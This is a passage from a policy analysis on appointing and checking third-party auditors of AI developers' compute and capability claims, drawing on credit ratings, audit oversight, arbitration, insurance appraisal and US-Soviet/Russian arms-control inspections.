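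The staff's study came out in December 2012, and its title page says that the Commission "has expressed no view" on the findings. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, the staff set out the costs and benefits of assignment, of changes to the rule on sharing information with other agencies, and of different ways to pay agencies, and recommended a roundtable. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that some investors and agencies supported assignment but most firms in the market opposed it. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013. Speaking there for the campaign group Better Markets, Hall argued in *Opening Statement of Stephen Hall* (2013) that the Act's other reforms would not do enough about the conflict of interest. No assignment system followed. In 2020 McGarrity's subcommittee suggested assigning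 at least two agencies at random to each bond, but dropped the plan after objections from the industry and from some of its own members. Section 939F was still law in April 2026, as the copy of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade* shows.

The Structured Finance Association, an industry group, says that assignment would harm competition. But competition for issuers' favor made ratings worse when Fitch grew, and McGarrity expects a rota to bring small agencies more work. The association's worry that service would decline is more serious, because an agency with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well. The Senate text tried to address this by rewarding past performance, though it may take years to find out whether a bond's rating was right. The association also says that a board would replace one conflict of interest with another. Dyess agrees that new conflicts would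 arise but prefers them to the old one.

The SEC estimated that the three largest agencies had issued about 94 percent of the outstanding ratings on structured products, so a lottery would have had to pick the same three again or give complicated work to firms with little experience of it. The SEC could have tested the objections by assigning agencies at random in part of the market, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But it had little reason to, because it had no deadline for acting and most of the industry was opposed.

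### Choice by an insurer

An insurer that will pay for an accident has a reason to choose an auditor who spots danger. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has both insured and inspected boilers since 1866. Similarly, an insurer could refuse to cover an AI developer until an evaluator it chose had tested the developer's model.

An insurer's losses are capped at the limit of the policy, though. If a failure could cost $10 billion and the policy pays at most $200 million, the insurer would bear only 2 percent of that loss. Insurers also compete, so a developer can switch to one that requires a lighter inspection. And insurers have no stake in some of the developers' statements that matter most to others. If a developer understates its training compute, for example, a rival state may suffer without anyone filing an insurance claim.

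### A list with strikes

Employers and unions in the United States often choose an arbitrator from a list that an outside body supplies. They take turns striking names until one is left, so each side can exclude the people it fears most but neither can impose its favorite.

Suppose there are five candidates to audit a developer, and both sides can guess how often each candidate would favor the developer in a doubtful case. The table gives these percentages for two different lists of candidates.

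| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced list | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| List drawn up by a friend of the developer | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| What happens | Rival strikes | Rival strikes | Appointed | Developer strikes | Developer strikes |

If both sides strike sensibly, the middle candidate is left, whoever goes first. On the balanced list, that candidate sides with the developer half the time. On the second list, the figure is 70 percent, even though the rival has just as many strikes. Giving the rival three strikes and the developer one would lower it to 60 percent. Giving the rival all four would lower it only to 50 percent, which the rival could get with two strikes on the balanced list.

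When two sides choose an auditor by striking names from a list of five, it is better to draw the list at random from a large accredited pool than to have each side propose two names and a neutral body add the fifth. With nominations, each side strikes the other's two names, so the neutral body in effect appoints the auditor. A random draw needs a large pool because, if only five evaluators in the world are qualified, whoever accredits them determines the list.

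Strikes also help the side that knows the candidates better. A developer that has worked with most evaluators will know which ones are stubborn, while a foreign government may have to guess. Candidates who want work also learn not to offend anyone, so they may compromise even when the evidence favors one side.

### Checks after the appointment

How an auditor gets the job mostly affects F. Other rules raise q, the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, or L, what the auditor loses when that happens.

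A back-check raises q directly. It works best when nobody knows, until the first auditor has reported, which parts of the audit the back-checker will repeat. However, the back-checker may copy the first result to save effort.

A full repeat by a second firm costs far more, and how many more false claims it catches depends on how differently the two firms work. If each firm misses a fifth of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, 4 percent of false claims will get past both. If half of each firm's misses come from a flaw in a test they both use, about 11 percent will. Two evaluators who run the same test with the same prompts are closer to the second case.

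Compulsory rotation lowers F by limiting how long an auditor can keep a client. Suppose an auditor earns 1 a year from a client and must leave after five years. An unfavorable report that gets her fired costs her 4 at the end of the first year but nothing at the end of the fifth. Rotation does little by itself, as Gujarat's old three-year limit showed. If the client chooses the next auditor, a reputation for leniency is as valuable as before.

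In Britain, the partner in charge of a company audit signs the report in his or her own name. The partner then stands to lose from a bad audit along with the firm, and cannot dissolve and start again as a firm can. Naming the inspector could backfire in a dispute between states, because her own government or the other one may put pressure on her.

Withdrawing an auditor's accreditation is a credible threat only while other firms can take over the work. Rating agencies long escaped liability by arguing that a rating is free speech, as Dyess explains. Standard & Poor's did agree to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department and several states over ratings from before the financial crisis, but only in 2015, seven years after the crash. An auditor who is liable only for passing false claims will also tend to reject true ones, or decline to give an opinion.

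### The American audit board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) combines several of these checks. American accounting firms used to review one another's work. Congress created the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with accounts that its auditor had approved. The board registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms and sets standards for them, while the SEC oversees the board and appoints its members (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026).

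Firms that audit more than 100 public companies are inspected every year, and smaller ones every three years. Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because they look risky, and some at random. They read the auditor's files but do not redo the audit, so they are better at catching missing work than a well-documented falsehood. The most serious findings appear in Part I.A of the inspection report, which covers audits where the auditor lacked enough evidence for her opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been right.

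The board often finds such faults. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* reports them in 46 percent of inspected audits across all firms in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rate was 12 percent in 2020, 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, and 20 percent in 2024. In 2025 it fell to 8 percent, compared with 34 percent for BDO and 33 percent for Grant Thornton, the next two firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Inspectors look for risky audits, so these rates probably overstate how common faults are among audits in general.

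Inspection results are also a poor guide to whether audits are improving. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the four firms' improvement in 2025 at 1 in 14,000. Either better audits or more lenient inspectors could explain it. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own association, credits the firms with fixing earlier problems. But the regulator was changing too. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board's chair was forced out in July 2025. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) calculates that 84 percent of the board's disciplinary actions that year, and 98 percent of its penalties, came before she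 left.

In January 2026 the SEC appointed her permanent successor, who had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, one of the four firms. He arrived after the year of the inspections but before the board published the results. Rules on independence in appearance are meant to address this kind of tie, though it is no evidence that anyone softened a finding.

Academic studies avoid part of this problem by measuring something other than the inspectors' own findings. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor had come under inspection, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) studied auditors whose checks of companies' financial controls had drawn more criticism from inspectors.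 These auditors went on to charge more and to fail more clients' controls, and the clients they failed tended to have misstated accounts. The second study is stronger evidence that inspections improve audits, because investors can trust figures that are wrong.

Besides issuing fines, the board uses the threat of publicity to put pressure on firms. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private for a year and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problem, as it did for two firms in September 2026. This gives the firm a reason to cooperate. The same approach could suit AI evaluators, because a developer that wanted to evade them might also find their weaknesses useful.

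### Who checks the checker?

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects auditors, the SEC oversees the board, Congress oversees the SEC, and voters elect Congress. A skeptic can say that each layer only moves the problem of whom to trust up one level. If the people at the top change their minds about enforcement, those below them soon notice, as American auditors did in 2025.

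The difficulty with a chain of checkers is that the level above keeps each level honest, so a corrupt checker at the top makes it safer for the one below to cheat, and so on down. The added cost is small. If every level repeats a fifth of the work of the level below, even an endless chain costs only 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ... = 1.25 times as much as the first audit.

One way to avoid having an unchecked auditor at the top is to have auditors check each other in a circle, so that A checks B, B checks C and C checks A. But they can also agree to go easy on each other, and firms in the same business are well placed to do so because they deal with each other repeatedly. Congress replaced accounting firms' reviews of one another for much the same reason.

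A circle is safer when its members want different things. The developer will look hard for mistakes if the auditor reports that it lied, and the rival will look equally hard if the auditor clears it. Together they check for both wrongful accusations and wrongful clearances, and no one has to trust either of them. But both need to see enough of the evidence to make a specific complaint, and the developer does not want its rival to see that much.

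The other reply is that the chain can stop at evidence that anyone can reproduce. If two people disagree about a pollution reading, a third can take another sample. If they disagree about whether the tested model is the one the developer committed to, anyone with the weights can recompute the code. An appointer can also test an evaluator with a model whose abilities the appointer already knows, without having to trust the evaluator or her supervisor. Where the evidence is secret, only the few people with access can reproduce it, and somebody has to choose them. Even so, it is much easier to settle whether a calculation gives the same result than whether an auditor is honest.

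This reply works better when an auditor reports a problem than when the auditor reports finding none. An evaluator who says that a model can break into a network can repeat the demonstration in front of witnesses, and an inspector who finds an undeclared training run can identify the machines used. An evaluator who found no dangerous capability, or an inspector who found no hidden run, has no comparable evidence to show.

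## When each side brings its own auditor

If a rival's own engineers search for an undeclared training run and find none, outsiders have more reason to believe the result than if it came from a firm the developer had hired, because the rival would gain from exposing such a run.

The developer can gain from having its own auditor too. Suppose the rival's engineers find a cluster of chips that was busy for six weeks but is missing from the developer's declaration. They have little reason to ask whether it was serving customers rather than training a model, but an auditor working for the developer would ask at once. Neither auditor has to be fair-minded, as long as each looks for what the other would leave out and somebody can judge between them. Trials in English-speaking countries work this way, and so does much international arbitration, where each side names one of the three arbitrators.

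### When opposed interests bring out the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study parties who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Suppose a developer ran ten tests for dangerous capabilities and shows a regulator eight. If the regulator knows that there were ten, and what kind of results the developer wants it to see, it should assume the worst about the missing two. The developer then does better by showing any result that is better than the worst case, so it discloses nearly everything even without a rival to present the other side.

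A regulator who does not know how many tests there were cannot reason like this. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between informants can help such a regulator if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because someone then gains from producing each relevant fact, but that it does not help in general. A rival informant also needs access to the evidence, a way to prove what it found, and opposing interests on the point in question. Two AI companies that compete for customers may both want a lenient definition of a dangerous capability, in which case neither will volunteer evidence that it is too loose.

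Evidence often does not exist until somebody looks for it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why one investigator may be a poor choice to look for evidence on both sides of a question. In a simplified version of their argument, a regulator has provisionally granted a restricted license. It will revoke the license if it receives only evidence against the developer, lift the restrictions if it receives only evidence in the developer's favor, and leave the license as it is if it receives both. Each kind of search succeeds half the time. The regulator cannot see how hard an investigator works, so it pays her only when her evidence changes the decision.

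If she searches on one side, she has a 50 percent chance of being paid. If she searches on both sides, the decision changes only when exactly one search succeeds, which also has a 50 percent chance. The second search therefore takes effort without improving her chance of being paid. Worse, if she finds evidence for one side and then finds some for the other, she has a reason to hide the second finding.

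The regulator could instead hire two advocates, paying one if it revokes the license and the other if it lifts the restrictions. Each is paid when his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which has a 25 percent chance, so both will search if the fee is more than four times the cost of a search. This argument assumes the regulator can't pay for good work directly. In Gujarat, back-checks made it possible to pay directly for good pollution readings, and an appointer that can test accuracy this way has less need of advocates.

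An expert's judgment may be impossible to prove, for instance when an evaluator says that a model would have passed a test with better elicitation. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study experts who know the truth, can lie about it, and want a somewhat higher or lower decision than the decision-maker would choose. They find that consulting a second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. If experts with opposite biases can also rebut each other, the full truth may come out. The result assumes that the decision each expert wants still depends on the facts, so it does not cover an auditor who wants the developer convicted whatever she finds.

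### Bribing two auditors instead of one

A second auditor can also protect against a corrupt first one. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models a company whose internal auditors are free but will collude with the manager, and whose external auditors are expensive but will not collude. Shareholders may do best to send in the external auditors at random. Harsher punishment for the manager leads him to offer the internal auditor a larger bribe.

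The assumption that external auditors never collude is generous. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, drop it and show how two corruptible auditors can police each other. Suppose a developer gains 10 if a false declaration passes. It has to bribe both auditors, so it can offer each of them at most 5. Whoever hired the auditors pays a reward of 6 to one who exposes the other's lie, and imposes a penalty worth 6 on the liar. One auditor's payoffs are then:

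| | The other auditor tells the truth | The other auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| She tells the truth | 0 | 6 |
| She lies | -1 | 5 |

The auditor does better by telling the truth in either case. The reward and the penalty both have to exceed the bribe. But the reward has to stay below 10, or the developer and one auditor could profit by arranging an exposure and sharing the reward.

The two auditors must also be unable to talk to each other. Kofman and Lawarrée think this condition is reasonable when the auditors come from a very large pool, and they note that collusion becomes easier if the same two auditors meet repeatedly. But frontier AI has only a handful of evaluators, and most of them know each other.

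Sending two auditors every time is expensive, but sending the second only sometimes can still prevent collusion. This works if the second auditor sometimes learns that she is second and the developer cannot tell whether she knows. It fails if the auditors always know who came first, or never know. An auditor who knows that her predecessor took a bribe is certain to collect the reward if she exposes him. To buy her silence, the developer would have to offer more than it has left after the first bribe.

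An auditor sent by a rival is expensive to bribe, because her employer wants to find a violation and will reward her for reporting one. But two rivals may agree to overlook each other's undeclared runs, and the public, which had relied on their hostility to expose violations, would hear about the runs from neither.

### How two auditors' mistakes combine

Even honest auditors make mistakes. Suppose each auditor misses 20 percent of violations and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of true declarations, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If either auditor alone can reject a declaration, a violation escapes only when both miss it, so the miss rate is 0.2 x 0.2 = 4 percent, the same as when a second firm repeats the whole audit. A true declaration passes only when both accept it, so the false alarm rate is 1 - 0.95 x 0.95 = 9.75 percent. If a declaration fails only when both reject it, the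 miss rate is 1 - 0.8 x 0.8 = 36 percent and the false alarm rate is 0.05 x 0.05 = 0.25 percent. The last two rows of the table apply these rates to 200 declarations, 10 of them false.

| | One auditor | Either may object | Both must object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| True declarations rejected | 5% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| False declarations caught, out of 10 | 8 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
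| True declarations rejected, out of 190 | 9.5 | 18.5 | 0.5 |

Neither rule improves on a single auditor in both respects. The rival will want one auditor's objection to be enough, while the developer will want to require objections from both, so the two sides can end up arguing about the rule before they discuss any facts.

A second auditor helps less when both tend to miss the same violations. If each auditor misses a violation with probability m, and the correlation between their misses is r, then both miss it with probability m² + r × m(1 - m). With m at 20 percent, that is 4 percent when their misses are unrelated (r = 0), 12 percent when r is 0.5, and 20 percent when their misses are identical (r = 1), which is no better than using one auditor.

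Two auditors who read the same doctored log are close to that last case, even if they are hostile to each other. If the developer doctored the log carefully, the rival's auditor will find it consistent too, however suspicious she is. She needs her own data, for instance from a duplicate measuring device.

A rival's auditor may object no matter what she finds. If one objection is enough to reject a declaration, every declaration fails. If two are required, the developer's auditor alone decides the outcome, and if he never objects, every declaration passes, true or false. So when both auditors are completely partisan, the outcome depends only on how many objections the rule requires.

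A less extreme partisan can be useful, mainly when she accepts the other side's claims. Suppose a hostile auditor rejects all 10 false declarations and half of the 190 true ones. Her objections are poor evidence, because only 10 of the 105 are right, but all 95 declarations she accepts are true. A finding against the side that hired the auditor therefore deserves far more weight than one in its favor.

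### Experts who know who hired them

Few professionals would object to everything. Some of the best evidence on how far they lean toward the side that hires them comes from criminal justice. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain sex offenders were. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts had attended a two-day training workshop and in return agreed to do paid work for a state agency. Weeks later they met a real attorney and all scored the same four case files, but the researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense.

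Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defense. The largest gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73 percent of the time. Not every expert showed the bias, and most people in the field try to be objective, according to Murrie.

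The experts used an actuarial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending and a rating of psychopathic traits, which relies more on the clinician's judgment. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, point out that the bias was more evident in the psychopathy ratings. Counting the chips in a data centre is more like using the actuarial tool, while judging whether a model could guide a novice through building a weapon is more like rating psychopathic traits.

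Otzipka and Volbert ran an experiment with 159 people who had some training in judging whether witnesses are credible, many of them still students. Each participant was told that the defense, the victim's lawyers or the court had hired them, then read a summary of a child abuse case. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, though the study had fewer participants than planned and could have missed a modest difference. Those working for the defense did, however, give more emphasis to evidence that undermined the child's statement than those working for the victim's side. Half the participants had to compare every piece of evidence with every hypothesis in a table. This did not make them more even-handed, which suggests that a structured worksheet does little to reduce partisanship.

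The researchers in these experiments decided who worked for each side, but in real disputes the parties choose, which can widen the gap. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the law blog the Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes the hired gun and the unconscious team player from the outlier, who sincerely holds a fringe view that happens to suit the client.

Experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. About two-thirds would work for anyone, but 9 percent would work for the defense and refuse the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those who would refuse the prosecution tended to oppose the death penalty more strongly. Likewise, an evaluator who thinks an AI developer is reckless may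 refuse to work for it, and one who thinks the fears are overblown may refuse to work for the developer's critics.

Two honest auditors can report very different figures simply because each side chose its own. Suppose ten auditors would measure the same training run, and each tends to report too high or too low, with these errors having a standard deviation of 10 percent across auditors. On average, the lowest of the ten would report about 15 percent below the true figure and the highest about 15 percent above. For a run of 3 x 10^24 FLOP, a developer who knew these tendencies would pick an auditor who reports roughly 2.5 x 10^24, and its rival would pick one who reports roughly 3.5 x 10^24.

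### What arbitrators do

Arbitrators owe a duty of impartiality even when one side has appointed them. In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, Puig and Strezhnev (2017) tested whether they meet this duty. They described a hypothetical dispute to professional arbitrators and told some that one of the parties had appointed them, and others that they would not know who had. In *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, a blog post on the project, Puig reports results for 266 participants. Those who knew which side had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side bear the costs of the case. Arbitrators have a lot of discretion in dividing costs, so the bias may be smaller on questions with a clearer answer. The experiment also could not show what happens when three arbitrators decide together.

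Critics of party appointment more often point to dissents. In investment arbitration, where foreign companies bring claims against states, a 2009 study found that every separate opinion by a party-appointed arbitrator came from the losing side's appointee. Van den Berg (2015) defends this finding in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*. For commercial cases at the International Chamber of Commerce, *Are Unilateral Appointments Defensible?* puts the share above 95 percent. Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay, in *A question of impartiality*, examined 117 dissents in investment cases and found a weaker pattern, with the losing side's appointees dissenting about three times as often as other arbitrators.

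These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because an arbitrator whose side has just won seldom has much to dissent from. A count of dissents also leaves out every appointee who signed an award against the party that chose him, which is the behavior we would most want to know about. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, considers most of the empirical claims about biased appointees deeply flawed, including those based on experiments. The experiment does at least compare similar groups, because it randomly assigned which arbitrators knew who had appointed them.

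Rogers argues that every arbitrator has biases, so removing the parties' appointees would not produce an unbiased tribunal. She sees the appointee as a devil's advocate who stops the others from agreeing too quickly, and as a counterweight to the other side's appointee. Users seem to like the arrangement. In a 2017 survey she cites, 79 percent said party appointments gave parties more confidence in the process, and only 7 percent were very confident that institutions would choose well.

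Brower, in *The Death of the Two Headed Nightingale*, adds that a losing party may be less likely to attack a tribunal it helped to form. Rogers replies that this defense mostly concerns the parties' confidence and neglects everyone else's. For AI, how much Brower's point matters depends on who relies on the finding. Two states with no court above them need the loser to accept the result, so the loser's confidence justifies a good deal of partisanship. An insurer or a member of the public benefits less from the loser's confidence.

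### Two auditors with the same client

French law has long required companies that publish group accounts to have two audit firms, which sign a single report. In *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009) found fewer signs of inflated profits at companies that used one of the four largest audit firms, and fewer still at companies that used two of them. But every company in that comparison had two auditors, so the result is better evidence about the effect of firm size than about the value of a second auditor.

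*Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (André, Broye and colleagues, 2016) compared France with Britain and Italy, where one auditor is enough. French companies paid more for their audits, and their accounts were no better on a common measure of quality, the part of reported profit that rests on unusual accounting estimates. That measure is crude, though, and the countries differ in many other ways. A theoretical paper, *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014), offers one reason a second auditor might not improve quality: when a small firm works with a large one, each may leave work to the other.

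Both French auditors work for the same company. In Krishna and Morgan's terms, they lean the same way, and adding a second expert who leans the same way as the first doesn't help. The French record is therefore weak evidence against using opposed auditors. It is stronger evidence against relying on a developer that hires two evaluators and presents their agreement as independent confirmation.

### Two appraisers and an umpire

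American home insurance policies commonly contain a procedure for disputes between opposed experts. If a storm damages a house and the owner and the insurer disagree about the size of the loss, either can demand an appraisal. The usual steps are these:

- Each side names an appraiser within 20 days.
- The two appraisers choose an umpire. If they cannot agree within 15 days, either side can ask a court to name one.
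- The appraisers value the loss separately. If their figures match, the matter is closed. If not, they submit their differences to the umpire.
- Any figure that two of the three people sign is binding.
- Each side pays its own appraiser, and the two sides split the cost of the umpire.

Insurance policies generally require the appraisers to be impartial or disinterested, even though each works for one side. American courts have disagreed about what this means, including whether an appraiser may take a percentage of the payout.

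Suppose a developer and a rival used the same procedure for a training run. Both appraisers put pre-training at 2.4 x 10^24 FLOP, but the developer's appraiser measures the reinforcement learning at 0.3 x 10^24 and the rival's appraiser measures it at 1.1 x 10^24. The umpire only has to resolve the reinforcement learning figure. If she thinks 0.5 x 10^24 is right, the developer's appraiser will probably sign, because she could otherwise agree on a higher figure with the rival's appraiser. The total would then be 2.9 x 10^24 FLOP.

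The umpire's view prevailed because the appraisers disagreed and neither could outvote the other. If both appraisers are loyal to their sides, the umpire has the deciding vote on every point they dispute, so each side will fight hardest over who she is. The parties could strike names from a list, but they also need a deadline and somebody to choose if they fail to agree, because a developer that is still training its model gains from every week of delay. Insurance customers can ask a court to choose. Under the United Nations' model arbitration rules, which both states and companies use, the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague can designate someone to make the appointment.

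The two appraisers are still useful because they give the umpire two worked calculations and a short list of disagreements. She therefore needs less time than an auditor who starts from nothing, and she sees fewer of the developer's secrets. But the rival's appraiser has to see many of those secrets.

An insurance appraisal normally settles the size of a loss and leaves the courts to decide whether the policy covers it, though the two questions are often hard to separate. In the AI case, the appraisers can measure the compute used for reinforcement learning, but whether it belongs in the declared total depends on what the agreement means, and an engineer has no special authority to decide that.

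### Giving the umpire less to decide

The parties can limit the auditors to reporting measurements that someone else can reproduce, such as the number of chips, their power use or a test score with its full transcript. Each auditor also reports how she took the measurements, but draws no conclusion about whether the model is safe. If two measurements differ, the umpire has someone take them again. The forensic evidence supports this up to a point, since experts favored their own side less when the instrument left them less to judge. But Otzipka and Volbert's participants favored their clients in what they emphasized even though their ratings hardly differed, so the agreement should list the measurements that both auditors have to report. English civil courts can similarly order opposing experts to write a joint statement of where they agree, where they disagree and why.

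This works less well for capabilities, because two evaluators who reproduce each other's scores perfectly can still disagree about elicitation.

Another remedy is to hide from the auditor which side chose her. The CPR Institute, a dispute-resolution body in New York, has rules that let each party select an arbitrator without the arbitrator learning which party did so. When Davis, a lawyer at the arbitration firm Aceris, described the rules, he knew of no reported case that had used them, and he expected difficulties with interviewing candidates and challenging appointments. Auditors' fees would also have to come from a common fund. Blinding cannot work for a rival's employees or a state's inspectors, because they know who sent them.

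Where blinding works, it removes an auditor's wish to please her client. But a developer can still choose an auditor who habitually gives low estimates, and an auditor with well-known opinions can guess which side chose her. Blinding also weakens the incentive to search. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates search hard because each knows which outcome she will be paid for. An auditor who doesn't know whose side she is on lacks that reason to look for what the other auditor would leave out.

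The rules can also require the umpire to choose one side's final figure, without compromise. Major League Baseball settles some players' salaries this way. An umpire who splits the difference encourages exaggeration. If the developer says 2 and the rival raises its figure from 5 to 6, the result rises from 3.5 to 4. If she must instead choose whichever figure is closer to her own estimate, a rival that goes too high risks having her choose the developer's figure.

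This restrains the two sides more when the umpire can measure more accurately. Suppose each side cares only about the average result, and the umpire is equally likely to favor either. If the rival raises its figure slightly, it gains the increase in the half of cases that it wins. But the midpoint between the figures also rises, by half the increase, so the umpire picks the other side's figure in a few more cases, and in each of those the rival loses the whole gap between the figures. The expected gain and loss balance when the gap equals 1/f, where f is the probability density of the umpire's estimate at the midpoint. If her errors follow a bell curve, that gap is about 2.5 times their standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.2 x 10^24 FLOP, the final figures would be about 0.5 x 10^24 apart. With 0.8 x 10^24, they would be about 2 x 10^24 apart, and she would have to endorse one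 of two figures that she probably thinks are wrong.

The method also works only for disputes about an amount. It cannot settle whether a hidden run exists, and it reduces to a yes-or-no question if the amount matters only in relation to a legal limit. If the limit is 4 x 10^24 FLOP, the developer's best final figure is just under it and the rival's is just over. The umpire then chooses between them by deciding whether the run was below or above the limit, which is what the parties would have asked her to decide without any auditors.

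## Inspection between governments, and of foreign firms

Two rival governments usually can't ask a court to name an umpire, as an insurance customer can, because there is no court that both will obey. The United States and the Soviet Union instead sent their own inspectors to each other's missile bases and took disagreements to a joint commission in which neither could outvote the other.

### Missiles under the INF Treaty

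Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side declared how many it had and where it kept them, and the other side's inspectors then spent 60 days visiting those sites to check the declaration.

After these baseline inspections, each side could make a limited number of short-notice visits to the sites named in the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the quota as 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, which adds up to 185 for each side. The inspecting side had to give at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, but it named the site only after the team had landed. The host then had nine hours to take the inspectors there, so it would have had little time to move anything it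 wanted to hide.

Other teams watched the destruction of the missiles and confirmed that bases had closed. The Federation of American Scientists hosts a history that gives the baseline figures, and the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported the totals when inspections ended in 2001.

| | American inspectors | Soviet, later Russian, inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline inspections | 114 | 31 |
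| All inspections, 1988 to 2001 | 851 | 540 |
| Facilities inspected | 133 | 31 |

The two sides had equal inspection rights. The Americans had more to check, because the Soviet Union had to give up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. But each American facility received about 17 visits on average, compared with about six for each Soviet one, because the United States had fewer places to inspect. A country that concentrated its AI chips in a few large data centres would similarly receive more visits per site.

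Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently at one factory on the other's territory, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans watched the gates of a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, and the Soviets watched those of a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, from the same history, reports that equal treatment of inspectors at the two plants became a significant issue in the first few weeks. The treaty's joint commission spent much of its first 18 months on problems with gate monitoring. The teams made two originals of each inspection report and each side kept one, so neither could alter the record later without the other noticing.

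The inspections stopped in 2001 as planned, although the ban continued. From at least 2013 the United States complained that Russia was violating the ban, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. The complaint was about a new missile, but the right to send inspectors at short notice had lapsed by then, and it had only ever applied to listed sites.

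### Counting warheads under covers

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Each side could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons ("Type One") and eight to sites that held only non-deployed ones ("Type Two"). The previous treaty had allowed 28 visits a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that one Type One visit covered what had previously taken two. The inspecting side again chose the site, this time after giving at least 32 hours' notice.

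Under New START, inspectors at a missile base picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host wanted to keep the warheads' design secret. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still see how many there were. A single sheet over all of them would have hidden the number, so each warhead needed its own cover, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* notes. The inspectors learned the number of warheads, which the treaty limited, and very little else.

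The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in 2011, according to the American government's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that when Russia announced an inspection, the Americans would announce one about a day later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Each side could see that if it obstructed the other's inspectors, its own would soon face the same obstacles.

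The same reciprocity made the system fragile. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after the West imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to resume inspections, arguing that travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States while American inspectors could still reach Russia. The United States replied that the sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* reports.

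In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of violating New START by keeping inspectors out, the first such accusation under the treaty, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Russia suspended its participation three weeks later, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Without inspections, the United States could no longer verify the number of Russian warheads precisely. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it still judged Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of 2022, because it had other sources of information. Neither country could penalize the other except by ending its own cooperation.

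### The right to refuse an inspector

International bodies employ their own inspectors, so disputes are instead about which people they send. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) chooses the inspectors who check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but its standard safeguards agreement requires it to propose each one to the state first. If the state objects, the agency has to propose someone else, and the state can withdraw its consent later. The only check on this right is that the agency's director general can refer repeated refusals to its board of governors if they impede inspections.

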